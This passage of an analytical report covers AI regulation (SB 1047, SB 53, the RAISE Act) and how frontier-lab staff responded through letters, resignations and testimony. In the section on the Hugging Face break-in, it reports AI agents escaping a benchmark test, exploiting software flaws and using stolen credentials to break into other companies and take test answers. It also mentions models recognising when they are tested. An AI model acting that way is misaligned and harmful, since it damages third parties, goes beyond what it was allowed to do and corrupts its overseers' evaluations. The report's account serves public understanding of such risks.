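The university lab uses a thousandth of the computing power set as the threshold. If computing power cost half as much, the frontier company's model would cost exactly $100 million, just low enough for the bill not to cover it.

Public universities may have been exempt from the bill, no matter how large a model they trained. The bill defined a developer as a "person", and its list of persons ended with "any other nongovernmental organization". The University of California is a state institution, so it arguably was not a "person" under the bill. A private university such as Stanford would have had the same duties as a company if it spent $100 million on training a model.

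### Duties, liability and whistleblowers

The bill dealt only with "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from an AI model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

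The developer of a covered model had duties at several stages:

1. **Before training**, it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety protocol with limited redactions. The protocol had to describe a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown.
2. **Before commercial use or release**, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
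3. **Every year**, it had to review its safeguards, hire an independent auditor (from 2026) and send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer.
4. **Within 72 hours** of learning about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, it had to report the incident to the attorney general.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules and seek damages and court orders. If the violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For the frontier company in the table, those limits would be $20 million and $60 million.

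The whistleblower rules applied more widely than the rest of the bill. An employee could tell the attorney general or the labor commissioner about any model that appeared to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to be covered and the company had broken no law. The company could not forbid this or retaliate. It also had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates to the person who complained.

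### What the August amendments changed

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August 2024, after months of criticism. The table compares the version that the Assembly committee analysed in June with the one that passed. Most of the changes listed are taken from *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill.

| Subject | June 2024 | Final text |
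|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid such a risk |
| Civil penalties | Possible before any harm or imminent threat | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties only |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, under a new nine-member board |
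| Fine-tuning threshold | Computing power only | Computing power and a cost of more than $10 million |
| Safety protocols | Sent to the new division | Published, with redactions |

Wiener's amendments dropped the division but kept the board and enlarged it from five members to nine. Some press reports overstated the changes. Fortune (2024), for example, wrote that the amended bill no longer included a new state body to oversee AI models.

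Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it still worried about overly broad enforcement and reporting requirements. After the Assembly passed the bill, Andrew Ng wrote in TIME that some revisions had made it "less bad" but that it was still a grave mistake.

### Open-weight models

Many practitioners opposed the bill because they feared companies would stop publishing open-weight models. Ng and Yann LeCun had already defended open release in the openness statement of October 2023. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, made the argument in detail on 6 August in *California’s well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem* (Li, 2024). She objected to a "kill switch" in all models above the threshold because she thought programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody else could shut down.

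Li's reading had some basis in the June version, where a "full shutdown" included stopping the covered model itself and only the clause about modified copies was limited to those "controlled by a developer". The Assembly committee nevertheless insisted that developers would have to shut down only models they controlled. Li's objection does not apply to the final bill, which Newsom vetoed, because it stated this limit for both the original model and its copies. A company would not have had to be able to shut down a model on someone else's computer.

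The amendments did not resolve a second objection, that the bill was harder to comply with for developers who publish their models' weights. Before releasing a model, a developer had to consider how others might retrain it or remove its safeguards, and had to withhold it if a modified copy posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and block users, but the developer of an open-weight model can't stop other people from making these changes.

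The Assembly committee supported the bill but had doubts about its rule on fine-tuning. The June version held the original developer responsible for a model until someone else's fine-tuning used nearly a third as much computing power as the threshold for the original training. The committee thought that guaranteeing a model's safety over such a range might be impossible. It cited OpenAI's advice that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after about 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

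Calvin replied that a developer would be liable only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm. If criminals could have done the same damage without the model, the developer would not be responsible. The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care also helped developers, because a company could meet the new standard by taking sensible precautions, even if they failed to prevent a disaster. Neither point removes the difference between open and closed models.

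Companies could also reasonably complain that the bill's wording did not tell them exactly what they would be responsible for. Read literally, the final definition of a modified copy included fine-tuned versions only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, although the drafters almost certainly meant to include versions that cost less to fine-tune.

Bengio (2024) replied to Li in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an article that Wiener's office had helped to place. He said that he had always supported open source but did not think it was good in all circumstances. He gave the example of an open image model that people were using to generate child pornography and that nobody could now withdraw. The example shows why release is hard to reverse, but the bill would not have prevented this misuse, because the crime was outside its definition of critical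 harm and the model was presumably far below its thresholds.

Wiener argued that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without placing an undue burden on open models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* went further, accepting that the bill might make companies think harder about releasing weights and saying that "this would not be a bad thing". The two sides therefore agreed, at least in part, about what the bill would do, but disagreed about whether future open models would be dangerous enough to justify discouraging their release.

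### Academic research

Li also predicted a "death knell" for academic AI, though she acknowledged that academic models were below the threshold. She argued that universities study models that companies publish, so academic research would suffer if companies published fewer. She also hoped for much more public investment in academic AI, which might one day take university models over the threshold.

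The better argument is the indirect one, that the bill could have harmed research by discouraging companies such as Meta from releasing open models. The bill's exemptions do not remove this risk. A lab with a $100,000 budget cannot train a frontier model, and a closed company will not normally let outsiders inspect its weights. Joseph Gonzalez, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that open models were essential for research, "including work on AI safety". But the damage would have depended on how companies reacted to the law, which nobody could know in advance, and research on models already published would have continued.

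The bill also offered universities a public computing cluster, CalCompute. The August amendments moved it to the University of California, but the plan depended on the state later funding it.

### Regulating a technology or its uses

Ng's main objection was that the bill regulated a general-purpose technology. He compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that a law can sensibly set rules for blenders, but that a motor's manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will use the motor in a bomb.

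This accurately describes how the bill worked, since its thresholds depended on the cost of training and not on what a model was for. It is less accurate about liability, because the bill required developers only to take reasonable care against critical harms, not to guarantee that none would occur. Li had similarly complained that developers would have to "predict every possible use of their model". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in his reply, *Dear Fei-Fei*, that the bill concerned a short list of extreme outcomes.

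The academics who supported the bill questioned whether the distinction between a technology and its uses helps in the worst cases. They asked what the "application" would be if a criminal used a model to cause mass casualties. The criminal will ignore any rule about applications, but the developer can take precautions. Ng's approach works better for medical devices or fake product reviews, where an identifiable business sells the product and a regulator can inspect it.

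Li correctly objected that SB 1047 did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Wiener had designed the bill for extreme risks, and California was considering other bills on deepfakes at the same time. The pause letter had led to the same argument about present and future harms.

Opponents had a stronger case when they said "reasonable care" was vague. Ng expected companies to hire many lawyers. The bill listed factors for a court to consider, including how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of similar companies, but practitioners had no settled standard for testing whether a model could help build a weapon. Bengio saw flexibility as an advantage because fixed tests would soon become outdated, though an engineer deciding whether a model is safe to release may well prefer a fixed test.

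Other claims against the bill were exaggerated. Lovely (2024) reported that LeCun asked whether SB 1047 would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". Most of that industry would never spend $100 million on training a model, so it would have had no duties under the bill.

Supporters also simplified the bill. The academics' letter said that a developer would owe damages only if its model contributed to a catastrophe, but did not mention that the attorney general could also seek penalties for violations that caused much smaller harm or only an imminent threat. Bengio wrote that companies should not "grade their own homework", but in the same article praised the bill for relying on their self-assessments. The bill's annual audits partly resolve this contradiction.

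### The letters for and against

Y Combinator, which invests in startups, organised a letter against the bill from more than 140 technology companies, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. But the startups Notion and Imbue supported the bill, and Imbue expected that it might one day have to comply.

In an *Open Letter* in September 2024, a group of professors, founders and engineers asked Newsom to veto the bill. The letter lists 228 signatures, but at least four people appear twice and the startup Kindo accounts for nine entries. More than a third of the entries belong to founders or senior executives, and investors and policy campaigners also signed. The practitioners include LeCun, the Berkeley professors Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, several researchers from Black Forest Labs, which develops image models, and Lukasz Kaiser of OpenAI.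 Some signatories commented that the bill was regulatory capture, meaning it would protect big companies from competition.

The academics' letter supporting the bill has 81 signatories, 37 of them PhD students. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, along with law professors, philosophers and many safety specialists. Berkeley's computer science department was divided, with Russell supporting the bill and Stoica, Zaharia and Gonzalez opposing it.

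On 9 September, employees of frontier companies published a statement supporting the bill. They warned that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons, and called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such risks. Axios counted around 120 current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* put the number at 113 and cited a San Francisco Standard breakdown showing that 37 signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta.

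Those 37 signatures are the most informative in the dispute because each signatory publicly contradicted their employer, whereas founders who signed the veto letter were usually defending a business interest. But the staff letter does not show what most engineers at these companies thought. Its best-known signatories include two safety specialists, Jan Leike, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, and Chris Olah, who studies interpretability at Anthropic. The published counts do not separate safety specialists from practitioners. The signatories also had a personal interest in the whistleblower rules.

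These lists show that practitioners with similar jobs, and sometimes the same employer, reached opposite conclusions about the bill. Like the earlier open letters, they can't show which side had more support among practitioners.

### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve" and said that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He feared this would give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings.

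Newsom's point about high-risk settings resembles Ng's argument. His point about smaller models would, if anything, justify regulating more developers, the opposite of what the startups wanted. He mentioned innovation but not open-weight models or academic research, the professors' two main subjects, so his message doesn't show that their arguments persuaded him. Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. His statement was published with *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

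Newsom then asked a group of researchers to propose better rules. Fortune (2024) reported that Li would lead the work and that her AI startup had raised $230 million.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener proposed a new bill, SB 53, in 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires major AI companies to publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risks and provides for reports of critical safety incidents, according to Fortune (2025). It also protects whistleblowers and revives CalCompute.

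The main difference is that SB 53 regulates what companies disclose, while SB 1047 would also have regulated what they could release. SB 53 has no general duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and no compulsory independent audit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that an earlier draft of SB 53 asked companies only to disclose whether they could shut down a model. SB 1047 would have required them to have that ability. SB 53 also has much lower penalties, with a maximum of $1 million per violation according to a California Legislature analysis. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation involving a newly trained covered model would have been more than $10 million.

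The change removes most of the original dispute over open-weight models. A company that publishes a model's weights must explain how it manages catastrophic risks, but it doesn't have to prevent others from modifying the model.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version still prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as SB 1047. Like SB 53, it does not require a shutdown capability.

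Prominent opposition to SB 53 was weaker than it had been to SB 1047. In a statement released by the Office of the Governor of California (2025), Li and the other leaders of Newsom's working group said the law moved California towards the "trust but verify" principles in their report. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright, after giving SB 1047 only qualified support. But industry resistance continued, and GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reported that some of the largest companies had spent millions on a late campaign against SB 53.

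The milder reaction is poor evidence that practitioners had become more willing to accept regulation. Li was commenting on a law that was based partly on her own group's advice and lacked the provisions she had attacked in 2024, so her views need not have changed. A better test would be how practitioners react to a new bill with SB 1047's liability rules and limits on release.

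## Statements, resignations and testimony by AI company staff

In 2024, 37 employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta publicly backed SB 1047, contradicting their employers. By August 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, had signed a statement on slowing AI development. In those two years it had become fairly common for company staff, even the engineers who train the models, to voice fears about advanced AI in public. But nearly all of the early warnings and most of the starkest later ones came from safety specialists.

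### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed dangers ranging from misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction, but most of the letter concerns whether staff are free to discuss such dangers. AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from sharing this information, and that whistleblower laws offered little help because they mainly protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

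They asked companies to commit to four principles:

- The company will not forbid criticism of its handling of risks, or punish critics by interfering with shares and other benefits they have already earned.
- It will give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- It will let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
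- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The whistleblower rules in SB 1047, which was then before California's legislature, would have met part of this demand.

Seven signatories gave their names. Six were former employees, and the seventh, Neel Nanda, still worked at Google DeepMind. The four signatories still working at OpenAI all signed anonymously, which fits the letter's claim that staff feared retaliation. Most of the named signatories had worked on safety, so the letter is weak evidence of what practitioners in general thought. At least three of the named signatories (Nanda, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler) signed *Pacing the Frontier* two years later, by which time Saunders and Ziegler worked for Anthropic.

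Many of the public resignations also came from safety specialists. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned early in 2026 with a letter saying the world was "in peril". Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, found that the letter gave few specifics.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into other companies' systems. It had been testing two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control*.

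The models found a previously unknown flaw in network software, gained extra privileges and reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the benchmark, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter its production systems and take the answers. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs.

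The models attacked Hugging Face to score better on a test, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI paused some of its training, and Sam Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". It gave practitioners an engineering failure to study, where before the argument had been abstract.

### What *Pacing the Frontier* asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week later, on 28 July. Its signatories wrote that leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said that society might need to buy time, but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on the engineering and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI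 development".

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement.

The list of signatories opened with 1,134 names, passed 1,200 within two days and had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Press reports in September still put the total at just over 1,300, so nearly everyone who signed probably did so in the first week.

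The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao) and Thinking Machines (John Schulman), as well as OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen. Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. Dean Ball, a critic of the 2025 superintelligence statement, signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures.

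A copy of the list of people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day shows a mixture of jobs. At least eight signatories describe their work as pretraining, including Nicholas Joseph, who leads it at Anthropic, and others work on reinforcement learning, infrastructure or chips. Many are safety specialists, and many others, such as recruiters, sales staff and a labour economist, do neither kind of work. We can't count the practitioners because hundreds of entries list either no job or only "Member of Technical Staff", a title that Anthropic and OpenAI use for both capability and safety work.

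### What share of staff signed

There are no reliable public counts of technical staff at these companies, so the table divides the number of first-day signatures by each of three assumed headcounts.

| Company | Signatures | Share of list | If 2,000 technical staff | If 4,000 | If 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 27% | 13% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
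| Meta | 62 | 5% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

A reasonable guess is that Anthropic and OpenAI each had 2,000 to 4,000 technical staff in mid-2026. If so, between an eighth and a quarter of Anthropic's technical staff signed on the first day, and between a twelfth and a sixth of OpenAI's. The signatures include recruiters and salespeople, which makes these shares slightly too high, but about 190 more people had signed by 2 August, which makes them slightly too low.

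The share of staff who signed is harder to estimate for Google and Meta because some of their signatories work on cloud services or virtual reality. Counting all of the two companies' engineers puts the shares well below 1%, but counting only their AI laboratories would mean excluding some of the signatures.

Signatories were very probably a minority of Anthropic's technical staff, since they would have been a majority only if the company had fewer than 1,066 technical employees. Anthropic's technical staff were more likely to sign than OpenAI's, unless Anthropic employed over 1.6 times as many. This difference may reflect whom Anthropic hires as much as what its engineers learned on the job.

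*Pacing the Frontier* has about ten times as many signatories as the employee letter on SB 1047, but signing it was also much safer. OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed it, as Stan reported, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

### Why they signed

Seventy people added a public comment on the first day. Some of the most informative comments came from practitioners who described changes in their own work. Joseph wrote that models were doing more of his team's work every month, including code optimisation and experiment design, and that this had greatly sped up progress. He was unsure where it would stop, so having a way to slow down seemed prudent to him. He reached his concern by extrapolating from something he could measure, rather than through the philosophical arguments of 2023.

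Others signed to encourage preparation. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but that a planned attempt would be better than a sudden reaction to a crisis. Schulman wanted to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, and hoped companies would start designing the mechanisms themselves.

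A few went much further than the statement. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment there, thought an indefinite ban on AI development might become necessary.

Several commenters had reservations. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that any tools would not be "expansive or excessive". His colleague Joseph Krisciunas called his endorsement conflicted, because he opposed regulatory capture and distrusted governments with technology this powerful. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet, and Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. Engineers had raised similar objections to SB 1047. People who might have opposed that bill could sign this statement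 because it left the design of the tools open.

At least one commenter, the Meta data engineer Walker Smith, cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason. The timing suggests it influenced others too, but the statement is about automated research, which had worried Anthropic's management since at least June.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* and resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, on 8 September. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining for three years, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. His resignation is more relevant here than most because he was a practitioner rather than a safety specialist.

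In a post on X, Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. He said that Anthropic's staff understood them well but raced anyway because they believed that no rival would be as responsible. He urged other researchers to consider calling "for different conditions" instead of just getting on with their work.

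His complaint was narrower than many headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would eventually have to cut corners. He also said that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them, which makes the tests less reliable. He knew how the models were built, but his warning was a prediction, and he did not report any particular wrongdoing.

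Two of Anthropic's safety specialists supported him within a day. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing models, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees were generally more concerned. The safety researcher Paul Christiano also saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

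Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate to the 10% median that ESPAI's respondents gave in 2022 for disaster through failure to control AI. Hubinger was considerably more pessimistic than those respondents, because he gave a similar figure for the next ten years alone, while the ESPAI question had no deadline. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all described what "AI developers" or "the people building AI" believe, and no survey supports such a general claim. Marks's remark about seniority differs from ESPAI's results, in which researchers with more years in their field were slightly less worried. He may still be right about Anthropic, where senior staff include founders who started the company because of such fears.

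Pachocki is the strongest example of a senior practitioner who took a similar position. Two days before Coxon resigned, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He favoured voluntary restraint and binding rules. But he argued that developers would need more powerful AI to make later systems safe, which is a reason to keep building it.

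The chief executives responded the following weekend. Amodei published an essay arguing that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent them on alignment. He proposed a three-part plan and committed Anthropic on its own to the first part, which was to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to its systems. Altman quickly agreed with the call to slow down, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was "right".

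Coxon left the industry and turned to politics. By October he was proposing AI rules for New York City, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Escape Human Control After Models Bypass Security Safeguards* (2026).

### Video testimonies and anonymous interviews

At the end of September, the safety non-profit Palisade Research released video testimonies by current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind on a website, frominside.ai. The speakers said that their fears were sincere and that AI companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. A Reuters report, The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (2026), quotes four participants:

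| Participant | Work | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist at Google DeepMind, known for interpretability | The chance of human extinction is at least 10%, which is "ridiculously high" |
| Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe | Alignment research engineer at OpenAI | Companies are racing "kind of blindfolded" |
| Rosie Campbell | Policy researcher at OpenAI until 2024 | OpenAI became more siloed, and its direction harder to influence |
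| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist of the non-profit Resolution, formerly at OpenAI and DeepMind | The risk is "ramping up pretty fast" |

All four work, or worked, on safety or policy. Palisade collected the videos for its campaigning on these dangers, so they cannot show how many engineers disagree.

In November, Axios published a report based on more than two dozen interviews about OpenAI and Anthropic, including with people who did not want to be named. Some of its sources believed that researchers could not control the most advanced models and that executives did not grasp the risks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders Over AI Safety*, Wright (2026) reports that some researchers thought humans would always be able to outsmart and control AI, however powerful it became, while others wanted to halt all training of new models.

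Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to ‘Trick Us’* (2026) calls the sources employees, but Wright describes them only as people familiar with the debates. Readers can't tell how many of them build models. The report is still useful because it includes optimists, who are missing from the signature lists and the videos.

### The argument for coordination

Staff who want AI development to slow down usually say their own company should not do so alone because its competitors would overtake it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating.

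In this invented example, two companies can each race or slow down. Both would lose 100 points in a catastrophe, which has a probability of 20% if both race, 10% if only one does and 2% if both slow down. A company that races while the other slows down also takes 15 points of business from its rival. The table lists company A's expected result first, then company B's.

| | B races | B slows down |
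|---|---|---|
| **A races** | −20, −20 | +5, −25 |
| **A slows down** | −25, +5 | −2, −2 |

If B races, A gets −20 by racing and −25 by slowing down. If B slows down, A gets +5 by racing and −2 by slowing down. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and get −20. If both had slowed down, each would have got −2. An agreement to slow down would solve the problem if each could check that the other was keeping it. *Pacing the Frontier* asked governments to make roughly this kind of agreement possible.

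Irving rejects this reasoning as an excuse. "If you’re doing a very dangerous thing, you should just slow down," he told Reuters, adding that companies were exaggerating how far this was purely a coordination problem. In the example, he would be right if the business at stake were worth 5 points instead of 15. A company that slowed down while its rival raced would then get −15, which is better than the −20 it would get by racing too. Slowing down would also be the better choice if its rival slowed down, so there would be no dilemma.

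The disagreement therefore depends on how much a company would lose by slowing down alone and how much safer that would make the world. Many at Anthropic seem to think it would make the world barely any safer, or even less safe, because a less careful company would take the lead. If A's slowdown left the probability of catastrophe at 20%, A would lose by slowing down alone even with only 5 points of business at stake. But people at any company can tell themselves that their rivals are less responsible, and Coxon thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pressing on.

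Events in 2026 partly support Irving. OpenAI paused some training after the break-in and later held back a model more powerful than those it had released, and Anthropic opened itself to evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Neither company collapsed, but both launched new models in September, and OpenAI had begun training a much stronger one on 28 August. These pauses were short or partial, so they do not show that a company could withstand staying behind for a year or two.

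The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, objected to the proposal: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." President Trump also refused to consider a slowdown, according to TechRadar's article *Pacing The Frontier* (2026). Bessent's objection is a serious one to slowing down American companies alone, but it does not directly answer the signatories, who asked for an international effort. He also offered no evidence that China would refuse a deal it could verify.

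The signatories also disagreed about China. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought coordination between American companies was feasible but feared an arms race with China. Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, wrote that China had shown a desire to work together on safety. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to the chief executives by complaining of "fearmongering", after Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world.

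Open-weight models make an agreement harder to enforce because a government cannot recall a model that anyone can download. Four days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Microsoft led 235 companies in a letter defending such models, and OpenAI later signed it, according to Willison. A company can support both, but an agreement to pace the frontier would eventually have to settle whether developers may publish the strongest models.

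### Whether the warnings are marketing

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics suspect AI companies of using the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that only large companies can afford. Warning that a product might end the world also makes it sound extremely powerful. The timing of the warnings added to this suspicion, because Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing its own offering.

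The suspicion doesn't fit Coxon well. He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, and he told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had publicly accused that company of irresponsibility, which was unlikely to promote it. The suspicion doesn't fit the anonymous sources well either, because they received no publicity or credit.

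A commercial motive is more plausible for executives, who can believe a warning and still profit from it. The New York legislator Alex Bores compared what companies say with what they pay lobbyists to do, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. This lobbying suggests that the public calls for restraint were not wholehearted. It also counts against the theory that OpenAI wants strict rules to shut out smaller competitors.

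In November 2026 a group of public figures accused Anthropic of insincerity and called for people to "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject its pursuit of recursive self-improvement. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) names signatories including the psychologist Steven Pinker, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf. It cites Anthropic's decision earlier that year to drop a promise to pause unsafe development, and the company's share prospectus, which disclosed that Claude wrote over 90% of its code.

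Sceptics who call Anthropic's warnings marketing think the company exaggerates the danger, whereas the Future of Life Institute thinks the danger is real and that Anthropic is making it worse. The institute quotes Hubinger's estimate as evidence against his employer. The statement reveals little about company staff, since the named signatories are mostly outsiders, and Babuschkin and Wolf have founded other AI companies. But employees who speak frankly may notice that critics can use their words against their employer.

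### What keeps staff quiet

Employees who hold shares have a reason not to say anything that would reduce their company's value, and the Right to Warn signatories feared losing benefits they had already earned. Coxon's early departure was unusual, since most other researchers who resigned over safety had done so after years of work, presumably with their shares secure. Confidentiality may also prevent someone who has seen an alarming test result from publishing more than a general warning, which outsiders cannot check.

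Some staff still fear for their careers. Of the 1,134 people who first signed *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 did so anonymously, although their employers included two companies that supported it. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from the public or future employers.

Staff may also have felt pressure to sign. Signing a text that the chief executive has signed is hardly rebellious, although *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt within their companies. On 4 June, almost two months before the statement, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause development. A junior engineer there who thought the idea was misguided would have seen the names of the company's founders and hundreds of colleagues on the list. There is no evidence that anyone signed under pressure, but people who disagreed had no opposing statement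 to sign and little to gain by speaking up.

An action that requires sacrifice would be a better test of conviction. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a post from May 2026, proposes that researchers pledge to stop capability work for a set number of months, but only if a set number of employees at every frontier company make the same pledge. A website would verify the names and publish the totals, but keep the names hidden until enough people had joined. Participants could take leave, or come to work and do only safety research.

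The pledge applies the coordination argument to employees instead of companies, so that nobody would have to stop work alone. But participants could lose their jobs, and some could not afford months without pay. Foreign staff on certain US work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and researchers in China might face worse than dismissal. The post's author had no secure way to verify where someone works without the employer finding out, and was looking for somebody else to run the project. The author also conceded that time may be running out for a walkout to have much effect, since researchers' absence matters less as models do more of the research.

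## Discussion on Hacker News, Reddit and X

Most practitioners never sign an open letter or talk to a reporter, but many argue about AI online, often within hours of news breaking. Hacker News, owned by the startup investor Y Combinator, is a discussion site for programmers and startup founders. The Reddit forum r/MachineLearning is for people who follow machine learning research. On X, formerly Twitter, researchers, founders and journalists follow one another in informal networks.

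### Why forum users are not a sample of practitioners

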